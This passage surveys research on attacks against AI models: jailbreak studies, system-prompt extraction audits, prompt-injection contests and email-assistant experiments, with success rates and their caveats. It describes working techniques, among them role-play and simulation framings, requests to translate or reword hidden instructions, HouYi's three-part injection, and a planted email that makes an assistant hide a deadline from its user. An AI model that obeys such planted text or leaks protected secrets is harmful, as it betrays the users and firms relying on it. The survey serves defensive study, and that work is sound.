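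Liu and colleagues put 40 prohibited questions to four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using each of their 78 jailbreak prompts five times per question, or 62,400 queries in all. The later version of GPT-3.5 gave a prohibited answer 53% of the time, and the later version of GPT-4 did so 30% of the time. One of their tables gives 39% and 29% for the same questions without a jailbreak, but these figures include two topics that both models always answered, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions. With those topics included, the jailbreaks would appear to add almost nothing on GPT-4. Without them, GPT-4 answered only 8 of 150 questions when no jailbreak was used, or 5%. The paper is inconsistent about these baselines, so they are a rough guide at best.

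The study also cannot establish which form of pretence works best. Character role-play appears in 70 of the 78 prompts, leaving only eight without it for comparison. The pretend research experiment was the most successful pattern on GPT-3.5, at 82%, but only two prompts used it. Two patterns that claim or simulate a special mode succeeded only about 20% of the time on GPT-4, but each was also used in only two prompts.

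The prompts also aged quickly. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three versions of GPT-3.5 released during 2023:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, a user with a prohibited question was much more likely to get an answer by asking it plainly than by adding a well-known jailbreak. The new version even refused to add one and one when the request included one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the prompts themselves. Small changes in wording raised the average success rate back to as much as 39%, which suggests that the safeguard was better at detecting the familiar texts than the technique behind them.

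A defence of that kind has to keep up with new wording, which can come from programs as well as people. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of how 92 people with varied expertise create jailbreak prompts. It also describes a working prototype that generates such prompts automatically.

Both collections are biased towards successful prompts, because users tend to share the ones that have worked for them. Neither study tested whether a prompt could extract a secret such as the door code. Shen and colleagues counted a response as a success if it actually answered the prohibited question, while Liu and colleagues required only a coherent response and did not check its accuracy. The rules the model broke were OpenAI's general policies, which it had learned in training, whereas the door-code rule was written by a single firm for a single assistant.

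### A test with a secret and a written rule

*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests situations closer to those an office assistant would face. Its 14 short scenarios draw on computer security and children's games and contain 19 rules, nine that forbid something and ten that require something. In one scenario, the model has a secret key that it must not repeat. In another, several named people have different rights to information, and each message begins with the sender's name.

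A program of a few lines checks every reply, for example by searching it for the key. Scoring is consistent and takes little computation, but it misses some leaked secrets. If the password is "Open Sesame", a model that prints it in lowercase passes.

The test has three parts. In 475 cases the conversation is unrelated to breaking a rule, in another 475 the user directly asks the model to break one, and in 745 the user tries something more devious. The researchers drew these tricks from their own successful attempts and sorted them into five kinds:

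- an innocent-looking task that would break the rule as a side effect
- a misleading, lawyerly reading of the rule
- a disguised request
- an announcement that the rule has changed
- a simulation or hypothetical situation

The training scene with the door code is an example of the last kind. An employee who types that management has lifted the rule is using the fourth kind.

GPT-4 scored well above the other models, with a nearly perfect score, but it still failed 93 of about 1,700 cases. Eighteen of those failures were on direct requests, and in the devious cases it broke 17 of the 19 rules at least once. Small open models did far worse. Meta's Llama-2 7B Chat obeyed rules that forbade something in 82% of cases when the user asked directly and in 50% when the user was devious. An early version of Mistral 7B obeyed them in 43% and 46% of cases, so it usually failed even without tricks.

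Two further results suggest that a model can be good at refusing dangerous questions but bad at keeping an arbitrary secret like the door code, so studies of harmful answers are a poor guide to how well it keeps such secrets. The chat versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which Meta and Google had trained to behave responsibly, followed the rules much less well than the raw models they came from. Mu and colleagues also gave Llama-2 7B Chat a little extra training on requests to break a rule, each paired with a refusal. Its success against devious users rose from 50% to 96%, although the training examples contained no tricks. The examples closely resembled the test in other ways, so the gain would probably be smaller elsewhere.

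The test leaves out much of what makes the office assistant vulnerable. The secret is already in the conversation, so the model never has to decide whether to open a file. No case has more than three scored user messages, so a story that builds slowly has little room to develop.

### How later models fare

Every model in these tests is long out of date, and so are many of the prompts. Shen and colleagues saw no new versions of the basic DAN prompt after October 2023. A famous prompt copied from a website is a poor test of a current assistant, because a refusal shows only that the assistant can resist an old prompt.

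Role-play as a technique has lasted better. In 2025, Ogundoyin and colleagues found that susceptibility to role-play attacks was the most widespread weakness among 14,904 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular purposes.

The 2026 audit by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues is more directly relevant because it concerns leaking a secret code rather than giving a harmful answer. Its system prompt forbade the model to reveal the code in prose or poetry, or through metaphor, translation, riddles, acrostics or games. Most of the models revealed it anyway, so listing the disguises in advance did not make the rule secure. It is unclear how many of the leaks were due to fiction, because the attacker, an AI agent directed by a researcher, could use any technique.

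The audit also covered many cheap and specialised models, including some tuned for role-play, so its total is little evidence about the strongest assistants. But according to figures that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite, role-play and storytelling account for more than half of the use of open models on OpenRouter, the service whose catalogue they tested. Developers who serve that demand can't train their models to stop playing characters, so they have to teach them to stay in character and still notice when a line of dialogue would give a real secret to the person reading it.

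## Prompt leaking: audits of how well models keep hidden text

A system prompt is in the same context as the user's question, so any part of it can appear in the answer. An instruction to keep the prompt secret is just more text in that context, and the model may follow the user's request instead.

Extracting the hidden text requires no unusual ability either. People routinely ask assistants to repeat, translate, shorten and tidy up text, and these tasks are the same whether the text is a travel policy or the assistant's own instructions.

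### Ways of asking

The simplest way to extract hidden instructions is to ask the model for them, sometimes while claiming authority. Developers train models to refuse this, so attackers more often ask for the instructions in a changed form, such as a summary or a corrected copy. The model then treats the instructions as text to work on, and its output contains most of them.

An attacker can also ask for the instructions in another language. Safety training covers some languages much less thoroughly than English, and a filter that searches replies for the prompt's English wording will miss a translation.

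The slowest method is to piece the prompt together from many answers, each of which reveals little. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that a system prompt usually describes the assistant's role and limits, so answering even an ordinary question about what the assistant can do may reveal part of it. A developer can hardly forbid such questions, since honest users ask them too.

### GPT-3 and Bing Chat

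Perez and Ribeiro published the first well-known measurements in *Ignore Previous Prompt* in November 2022. They used 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications to test two attacks on GPT-3: prompt leaking and "goal hijacking", in which attackers make the application print a string they choose.

Perez and Ribeiro's best settings hijacked the goal 58.6% of the time and leaked the prompt 23.6% of the time. A plain order to print the prompt leaked it only 2.9% of the time. Presenting the request as a spelling correction raised the rate to 12.1%, and a small change of wording then roughly doubled it. Even on GPT-3, which had little training in refusing anything, asking the model to transform the prompt worked much better than asking for it plainly.

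Three months later, Microsoft's Bing Chat, a much more prominent product, had the same problem. Within days of the chatbot's launch in Microsoft's search engine in February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to print its instructions, and Ars Technica reported the leak. The instructions included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name.

Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. Without that confirmation, outsiders could not have been sure, because a language model can write a convincing system prompt even if it was never given one.

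### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, dealt with this doubt by attacking services whose prompts they had set themselves. A service with a secret prompt p answers a query q with f(q) = LM(p, q), where LM is the language model. The attacker sends a series of queries a₁, …, aₖ and builds a guess from the replies:

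g = reconstruct( f(a₁), …, f(aₖ) )

The strict test of success is that every sentence of p appears word for word in g. The looser test allows for small differences:

LCS(p, g) / |p| ≥ 0.9

Here |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the prompt and the guess, with gaps allowed. A guess passes if LCS is at least 90% of |p|.

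The researchers wrote five queries by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into a hundred more. They tried these on 11 models with 853 test prompts from three sources. By the looser of two tests, the average success rate ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95% for the largest Llama-2 chat model. On GPT-4 they used only the 15 best queries to save money, but still extracted 86% of the prompts by the looser test and 63% by the strict one. An attack on a single GPT-4 prompt cost less than a dollar.

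These rates are for an attacker who asks many times and keeps the best answer, so a single query would succeed less often. Zhang and colleagues still regard them as a lower bound, because a real attacker could send many more queries and tailor them to the target. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the Llama-2 chat models all leaked their system prompts even though special markers separated those prompts from the user's message.

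An attacker who doesn't know p needs another way to check a guess. The method that Zhang and colleagues used relies on consistency, since a real prompt tends to come back the same each time and an invented one tends to change. They trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction eᵢ contains, given the other extractions from the same service:

P(eᵢ) = E[ h(eᵢ | the other extractions, in random order) ]

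In this formula, h is the small model's estimate, and E averages it over different orderings. The attacker keeps the extraction with the highest P. When P was at least 0.9, the extraction was correct more than 90% of the time on most of the models tested, and about 80% of the time on Alpaca-7B. The check can still fail if a model leaves out the same passage every time or keeps returning the same made-up text.

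They then tested commercial chatbots, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. They asked each chatbot for its instructions in several languages, translated the replies back into English and compared them. Agreement between languages gave them some confidence in the result, but they had an original to compare only for Claude 3, because a version of its prompt had been made public in March 2024.

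A stolen prompt can also reveal which model a service uses. Zhang and colleagues ran each recovered prompt on six candidate models and picked the one whose answers were most like the service's. This method identified the right model for 72% of 60 test services.

### Applications on the market

An application can be harder to attack than the model inside it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, began by trying the known methods on ten commercial applications, and had partial success on only two. (Liu and Deng also led the work that sorted jailbreaks into ten patterns.)

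Some applications resisted injection without necessarily being designed to. One was a service for weighing up decisions, which the researchers call DecisionAI. It rewrote the user's input before analysing it, which removed the characters meant to break up the prompt. It then listed the pros and cons of the injected command as if the command were a decision. Other applications accepted only input in a fixed format, or timed out before showing a result.

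The researchers concluded that an attack has to make the model treat the planted text as a question to answer instead of data to analyse. They built a tool, HouYi, whose attacks have three parts. The first part looks like the input that the application expects, the second separates it from what follows, and the third contains the attacker's real request. HouYi uses a language model to work out what the application does from its normal replies, draft an attack and revise it after each failure.

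HouYi succeeded on 31 of 36 commercial applications, and ten vendors, including the maker of the note-taking program Notion, confirmed the findings. Success meant that the attacker could obtain the application's prompt or use the underlying model for unrelated work at the vendor's expense, though the count of 31 is often repeated as a figure for stolen prompts alone. In the trial on ten applications, Liu and colleagues did not check whether a printed prompt was real or invented.

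Applications with little software around the model did worse. In November 2023 OpenAI began letting users build custom GPTs, and the same month *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) described attacks on 216 of them. With up to three attempts on each, the researchers extracted the system prompt from 97.2%. Some of these prompts included instructions not to share them.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025). They drew a random 5% sample from a list of 349,000 custom GPTs and dropped 1,813 that they could no longer reach. They then used an automated tool to send a fixed set of prompts to the remaining 14,904, and report that 92.2% were vulnerable to system prompt extraction.

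Because the sample was random, the 92.2% figure is a much better estimate for the whole store than a hand-picked list would give. It is less informative about how well models keep secrets, since it probably includes GPTs that were never told to hide their instructions as well as GPTs that were told to and failed. Ogundoyin and colleagues assume that some makers publish their GPTs with little or no protection.

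Explicit instructions not to reveal the prompt may help somewhat. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they were effective against the attacks it tested, yet custom GPTs have leaked in spite of them. These results could both hold if an instruction stops many attempts but not all, since an attacker who can try three times needs only one success. The same paper found GPT-4.1 slightly more resistant than GPT-4, though both were highly vulnerable. Its authors suspect that short prompts leak more easily than long ones.

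### An audit of 363 models

The NEVAN audit, which Zoppi Serpa and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids both uncertainties. Every model received the same system prompt, which contained a random 16-character code and an instruction to protect it. A capture counted only if the exact code appeared in a reply, so an invented answer could not pass. Password games such as Gandalf use a similar design, but this audit applied it to an entire catalogue.

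The researchers started with the list of models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, as it stood on 6 October 2026. After they removed duplicates and models that don't hold conversations, 363 entries remained. The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a researcher steering it. Software between the agent and its targets blanked out the secret code in every reply, so the agent learned that it had succeeded but never saw the code and could not carry it into another conversation.

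The researchers discarded 17 of the 363 models, mostly because they couldn't be tested with text. The agent extracted the code at least once from 296 of the remaining 346 (86%).

Most of the models revealed their hidden text quickly. A handful of techniques prepared in advance worked on 234 models, and techniques that the agent took from published research worked on two more. The researcher then left the agent to run alone for about five and a half hours, and it extracted the hidden text from another 59. In nearly all the successful conversations, the attacker sent only one message.

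The agent also captured four models released after the list was fixed, bringing the total to 300. Of these captures, 170 involved a language other than English, and another 73 came from asking the model in English to reword its instructions or change their layout. So about four in five captures came from a request to rework the whole prompt, which included the secret. A random code has no French equivalent, so a model that translates its instructions faithfully will copy the code unchanged, even though the system prompt bans translation.

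The agent used more varied methods for the other 57 captures. For example, it got 21 models to treat the conversation as a document and fill in a form about its contents. Only three models revealed the code when asked to repeat their instructions word for word.

But these counts don't show which techniques work best. Each model left the queue once it was captured, so the agent tried later techniques only on models that had resisted the earlier ones. French accounts for 119 captures largely because the agent tried it first.

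### The models that held

About half of the 50 uncaptured models were OpenAI's, including the original GPT-5 and every model in the catalogue from the GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were also uncaptured, as were Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and its Flash models from 3.6 to 3.8, and xAI's Grok 4.6 and 4.7.

The agent did get the code from slightly older models from the same companies: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. Newer models were not always more resistant. GPT-5 did not leak the code, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. Mistral Large 4, one of the four late additions, also leaked it, as did DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model running the attack.

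In the last phase, the researcher directed the agent through about 2,700 more conversations with the models that had resisted best, using forged system messages, invented languages and many other techniques. The agent succeeded only once more. This is fairly good evidence that the leading developers had made their models better at protecting this kind of secret by autumn 2026.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues decline to call any of the 50 robust. A failed attack shows only that these techniques didn't work when this agent used them. Hermes 3 405B, an older open model based on Llama 3.1, didn't leak, but its smaller 70B version did. The 405B model is unlikely to be better protected than Claude Opus 4.8, so the agent may have missed an approach that would have worked.

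Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro leaked part of the code, but the researchers did not count it as captured either, because their rule required the whole code in one reply. The rule would also miss a code that a model had spelled out or encoded. The researchers noticed differences in MiMo's behaviour that an attacker might use as an "oracle", a source of small clues about whether a guess is right.

A capture is also limited evidence, because it records a single lapse and does not show that the model would produce dangerous material. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used a meaningless code, which they labelled a secret in the system prompt without explaining what it was for. A model might be less likely to reveal a string if told that it opened a customer database. The researchers leave that question for future work.

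The tests also left out tools, stored files and any filters a company might place around its model. They therefore most closely resemble an employee typing to an assistant whose developer has put the door code in the system prompt.

### How much a leak matters

The simplest advice is to keep the code out of the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says developers should not treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. It attributes the real risk to what developers store in the prompt or rely on it to prevent, rather than to the disclosure itself.

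If the system prompt contains the login details for a database, an attacker who extracts them can access the database without the assistant. OWASP advises developers to keep such details in systems that the model cannot read directly. The software that runs a tool can add the login details after the model has written its tool call, so the model never needs to see them.

Rules are a less obvious case. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. Knowing the limit would help an attacker do that only if the chatbot were enforcing it. If the bank's payment software refuses anything above $5,000, it does no harm for customers to know the figure. The same is true of the office's managers-only rule if the search software enforces it.

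Some companies have a commercial reason to keep their prompts private. Many products consist of a well-written prompt and a model that anyone can rent, and people buy and sell prompts in online marketplaces. Zhang and colleagues note that someone who has the prompt can essentially reproduce such a product. This copying hurts the developer but does not expose users' data. The publication of Claude 3's prompt suggests that the product did not depend on keeping it secret.

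System prompts are hard to keep secret in any case. Public collections on GitHub contain what their compilers say are the system prompts of Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including details of their tools. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that these collections have more than 137,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. OWASP's guidance links to several of them, and the *PromptKeeper* researchers used one as test data.

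Tool details are less sensitive than passwords but more sensitive than harmless wording. They don't give access to anything by themselves, but an attacker can learn from them what the assistant can do and what form its tool calls take. This could be most useful to the stranger, who has to plan the email in advance. If the firm uses a well-known product, the stranger may be able to look up its prompt. Such knowledge isn't essential, since HouYi began each attack without the application's prompt, but HouYi had the advantage of seeing the replies.

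According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP's latest list, from August 2026, renames the risk "hidden context exposure" and extends it to any text that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can get the model to repeat. For the office assistant, that would include the descriptions of its tools and the documents it has just retrieved. SecureFlag, a security training company, advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of it. Developers can respond by taking secrets out of the system prompt, but an assistant that answers questions about private files needs their contents in its context.

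## Contests in which people attack a guarded assistant

In the audits of hidden prompts, a small research team chose the techniques. A contest gives hundreds or thousands of people a target, a precise test of success and usually a chance to win money. Together they have more ideas than one team, and they can revise an attack when it fails. A fixed list of attack prompts cannot adapt in this way. According to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, fixed attacks had stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025, but attackers who adapted still got through. As CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out, real attackers also keep looking for new techniques and tailor them to each target. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

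### Games with a secret to guard

More than 2,800 people from over 50 countries took part in HackAPrompt, an early contest that Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. Each of its ten challenges was a small application, such as a translator into Spanish, with a gap for the contestant's text. Contestants had to make the model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, which allowed a program to judge the result. Some challenges blocked certain words. Shorter prompts scored higher, and prompts that worked on ChatGPT counted double because it had been the hardest target in trials.

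The organisers believed their applications were robust, but contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within days. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis and may have no solution.

Contestants wrote over 600,000 prompts. Of the 560,161 they tried on the practice page, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 they entered for scoring. The models were the same in both cases, but people practised first and then entered what had worked. A contest's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes practice attempts.

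*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players attacked each other's pretend bank accounts, each guarded by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each player wrote instructions meant to make the model say "access granted" only to someone who entered the right code. Attackers, who saw neither the instructions nor the code, could trick the model into revealing the code or into saying "access granted" without it. A successful attacker took some of the defender's money, and the defender earned a little when an attack failed. The published collection contains 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences.

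The game accepted a defence only if the right code opened the account. This ruled out models that refused everybody, which would be unbreakable but useless. An office assistant has a similar problem, because it has to send email for the employee while ignoring a stranger's instructions.

Successful attacks spread quickly. Most early players simply asked for access. Many then switched to a role-play in which the model was a talking door with a new code, and later to a rare word fragment that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) explains that the game showed players the text and outcome of every attack on their own account. Toyer and colleagues saw players borrow ideas from attacks that had beaten them and use those ideas against others.

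They also tried several strategies from the game on real applications. The strategies made it easier to build working attacks, even though the applications were quite unlike a pretend bank. This is good evidence that the techniques carry over, but it doesn't show how often they would work.

The 2024 capture-the-flag contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, also let contestants write the defences. The "flag" was a string of letters and digits in the system prompt, and the models guarding it were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 70B Chat. The contest produced about 137,000 attacks, according to *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Attackers therefore faced defences written by many people instead of a few picked by the organisers.

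In Gandalf, a web game from the security company Lakera, players try to get a password out of a model, and each level has its own defence. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) reports that more than a million people had submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses since May 2023. The paper treats a player's whole session at a level as a single attack. This is sensible because someone who fails 30 times and then gets the password has still beaten the defence.

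In all four games, attackers type directly to the model, like the employee who wants the door code.

### An email contest from start to finish

In LLMail-Inject, a contest Microsoft organised with academic partners, contestants acted as strangers emailing a simulated user whose assistant could read and send mail. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past any defence, and make the assistant call its email tool with the right address and content.

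The contest had four levels. At the two simplest, the user asked for a summary of the latest two or ten emails, which always included the attacker's. At the third, the user asked about a project and a search selected the ten most relevant emails, so the attacker had to write one that the search would select. At these three levels, the attacker only had to get the assistant to send the word "confirmation" to a given address. At the fourth, the attacker had to steal information by getting the assistant to find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

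Each level had five defence settings and two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, making 40 combinations across all levels. Contestants knew how the defences worked but could not see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. After each attempt, the website showed them which stages their email had passed.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It had 621 participants and 370,724 submissions. (Abdelnabi and colleagues count 292 teams, while Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) gives 224.) About 362,000 of the emails reached the assistant. The organisers let the assistant process even the emails that a detector had flagged, so they could see what those would have done:

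| Outcome | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 emails at the bottom of the "not flagged" column succeeded, less than 1% of all submissions. Most attempts failed because the assistant never called the tool, which happened with nearly nine in ten of the emails that reached it. The detectors also stopped many attacks, flagging 88% of the emails that drew a fully correct tool call.

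Flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time, and unflagged ones only 4%. An email that states its demand plainly is more likely to make the model comply but is also easier to detect, so attackers had to give up some effectiveness to avoid detection. The overall rate is a rough figure because contestants sent some emails just to see how a defence would react.

A rate per submission also depends on how long teams practised at each level. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore prefer the share of attempting teams that eventually succeeded. The middle column below gives this share for the theft level with GPT-4o-mini, and the last column covers all four levels.

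| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the email's text | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting (marking outside text as data) | 53% | – |
| TaskTracker (reading the model's internal activity) | 44% | 159 |
| Second language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | – |

The number of attempts varied widely between teams, and the averages in the last column don't show that a few teams needed thousands. A program would keep trying after 500 failures, when a person might give up.

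The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025, with 218 new participants and 90,916 submissions. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were on. The organisers had changed many things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most.

Many successful emails looked like ordinary office mail. In one, the sender posed as a friend in trouble with the boss because the reader had forgotten to send a confirmation. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on models that had not taken part, 58% worked on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on older benchmarks built from fixed templates, so those benchmarks made it look much safer than it was.

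The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on patterns in the successful ones. Ninety of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 did not revise any email after a failure, so a persistent attacker could probably do better.

### Gray Swan's contests against AI agents

The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people attack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In March and April 2025, it held one with the UK AI Security Institute in which contestants tried to make agents break the policies of the organisation using them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who gets a medical assistant to open another patient's records. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, a rate of about 3.4%, and awarded $171,800 in prizes.

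The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. Both are higher than the overall rate of 3.4%, so they must leave out many attempts. Even so, the gap suggests that planted text was more effective than direct attacks.

A later Gray Swan contest covered only indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. To count as a success, an attempt had to make the agent perform the attacker's action and then give the user an answer that showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline and has no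 reason to suspect the assistant.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with attacks succeeding 8.5% of the time. The rate was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Among Anthropic's models, it was 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a hard science test, so general ability doesn't explain the difference between them. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more.

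Attacks that beat strong models usually worked on weak ones too. The researchers reran 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

The most widely applicable attack was a form of virtualisation. One contestant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. People had used this technique in 2023 to get chatbots to break their rules, and it still worked years later when the text came from a stranger's document.

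Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reports a benchmark that gives attackers 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company. The rate was 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models.

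Human contestants may soon find few new attacks that work with their current methods. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from Gray Swan's contest now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when they built a team of AI agents that share notes as they refine an attack, the agents found injections that worked on models with good contest results. These injections only had to trigger a harmless tool call that the user had not asked for, so they show that the models still follow planted instructions, but not that the models would send out private data.

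### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and that chance rises to about 95% after 300 attempts.

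Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are easier than others. Someone who has failed 14 times is probably facing a hard one. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of all targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target succeeds is only 43%.

The figures that Schneier reports show an effect of this kind. The last column is calculated from the formula:

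| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Gray Swan's contest shows the same clustering. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, roughly 325 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, we would expect about seven scenarios with no successful attack. There were 24, though part of the difference may be because contestants did not spread their attempts evenly.

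Learning, by contrast, may make the formula underestimate the attacker's chances. A contestant who finds out why an attack failed can write a better one, and Tensor Trust players could copy from each other.

A low attack success rate may still not protect a mailbox. If an email has a 0.5% chance of working at each firm and an attacker sends it to 1,000 firms, it will succeed at five of them on average, even if the outcomes are correlated. A firm cannot recall a message once its assistant has sent it.

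Success rates in contests also include the clumsy attempts people make while learning. An attacker can practise elsewhere and send only the version that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A rehearsed email could therefore be far more likely to succeed than a rate of 0.5% suggests.

### Prizes, invented secrets and feedback

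Prizes attract skilled people but also influence what they attack. HackAPrompt offered a separate $2,000 prize for the best attack on FlanT5-XXL, an open model from Google, and its organisers think this partly explains why contestants chose that model so often. A model that few people attack can look safer than it is. Gray Swan reduced this problem by hiding the models' names. The size of a prize also sets a rough limit on effort. A thief who expected to gain millions from a company's mailbox might work much harder than someone competing for a share of the $10,000 in LLMail-Inject.

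The secrets in these contests are mostly harmless. Printing a set phrase or emailing the word "confirmation" hurts nobody, so such requests contain little that would make a model refuse. Kurakin and colleagues point out that a model may refuse an obviously harmful action because of what it has learned about security, even when the injected text has misled it. Contests with harmless goals may therefore exaggerate how easily an attacker could steal something valuable.

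Gray Swan's contestants could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which action they had to trigger. An outside attacker would usually know neither. The organisers had also asked vendors to turn off any filters around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

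LLMail-Inject gave contestants less information, and its winner, @0xSombra, complained about not being able to read the assistant's replies, arguing that "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". If a firm uses a well-known product, an attacker can buy the same product and see every reply. That would give the attacker better feedback than the contestants had, though not on the firm's own documents or settings.

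In February 2026 the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an assistant a real email address and a file of secrets, and invited the public to make it leak them. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) reports 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days and no leak. By the time Willison (2026) wrote about the contest in June, there had been 6,000 attempts, still without a leak.

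If those attempts had been independent and equally good, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. But the number of attacks made the test easier for the assistant. After about 500 emails, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. It also began to skip emails that looked like earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. In normal use, a malicious email would arrive among genuine messages, without that warning.

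Most of the senders also tried only once and did not build up a conversation. Irarrázaval thinks an attacker who exchanges twenty emails with the assistant is more dangerous than one who sends twenty variations at once.

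## Laboratory experiments on assistants with email and files

Laboratory experiments make it easier than contests do to find out why an attack works, because researchers can send the same planted email a hundred times and change one thing, such as the model, its tools or the user's request. However, the researchers have to supply the attacks themselves, while a contest shows what many people can achieve against a fixed target.

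### The first demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced and named indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. At the start of that year, most research on prompt injection still assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

Researchers built mock assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. The tools returned only prepared material, so no attack touched a real mailbox. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, a live product, by hiding instructions in web pages that it could read through a sidebar in Microsoft's browser.

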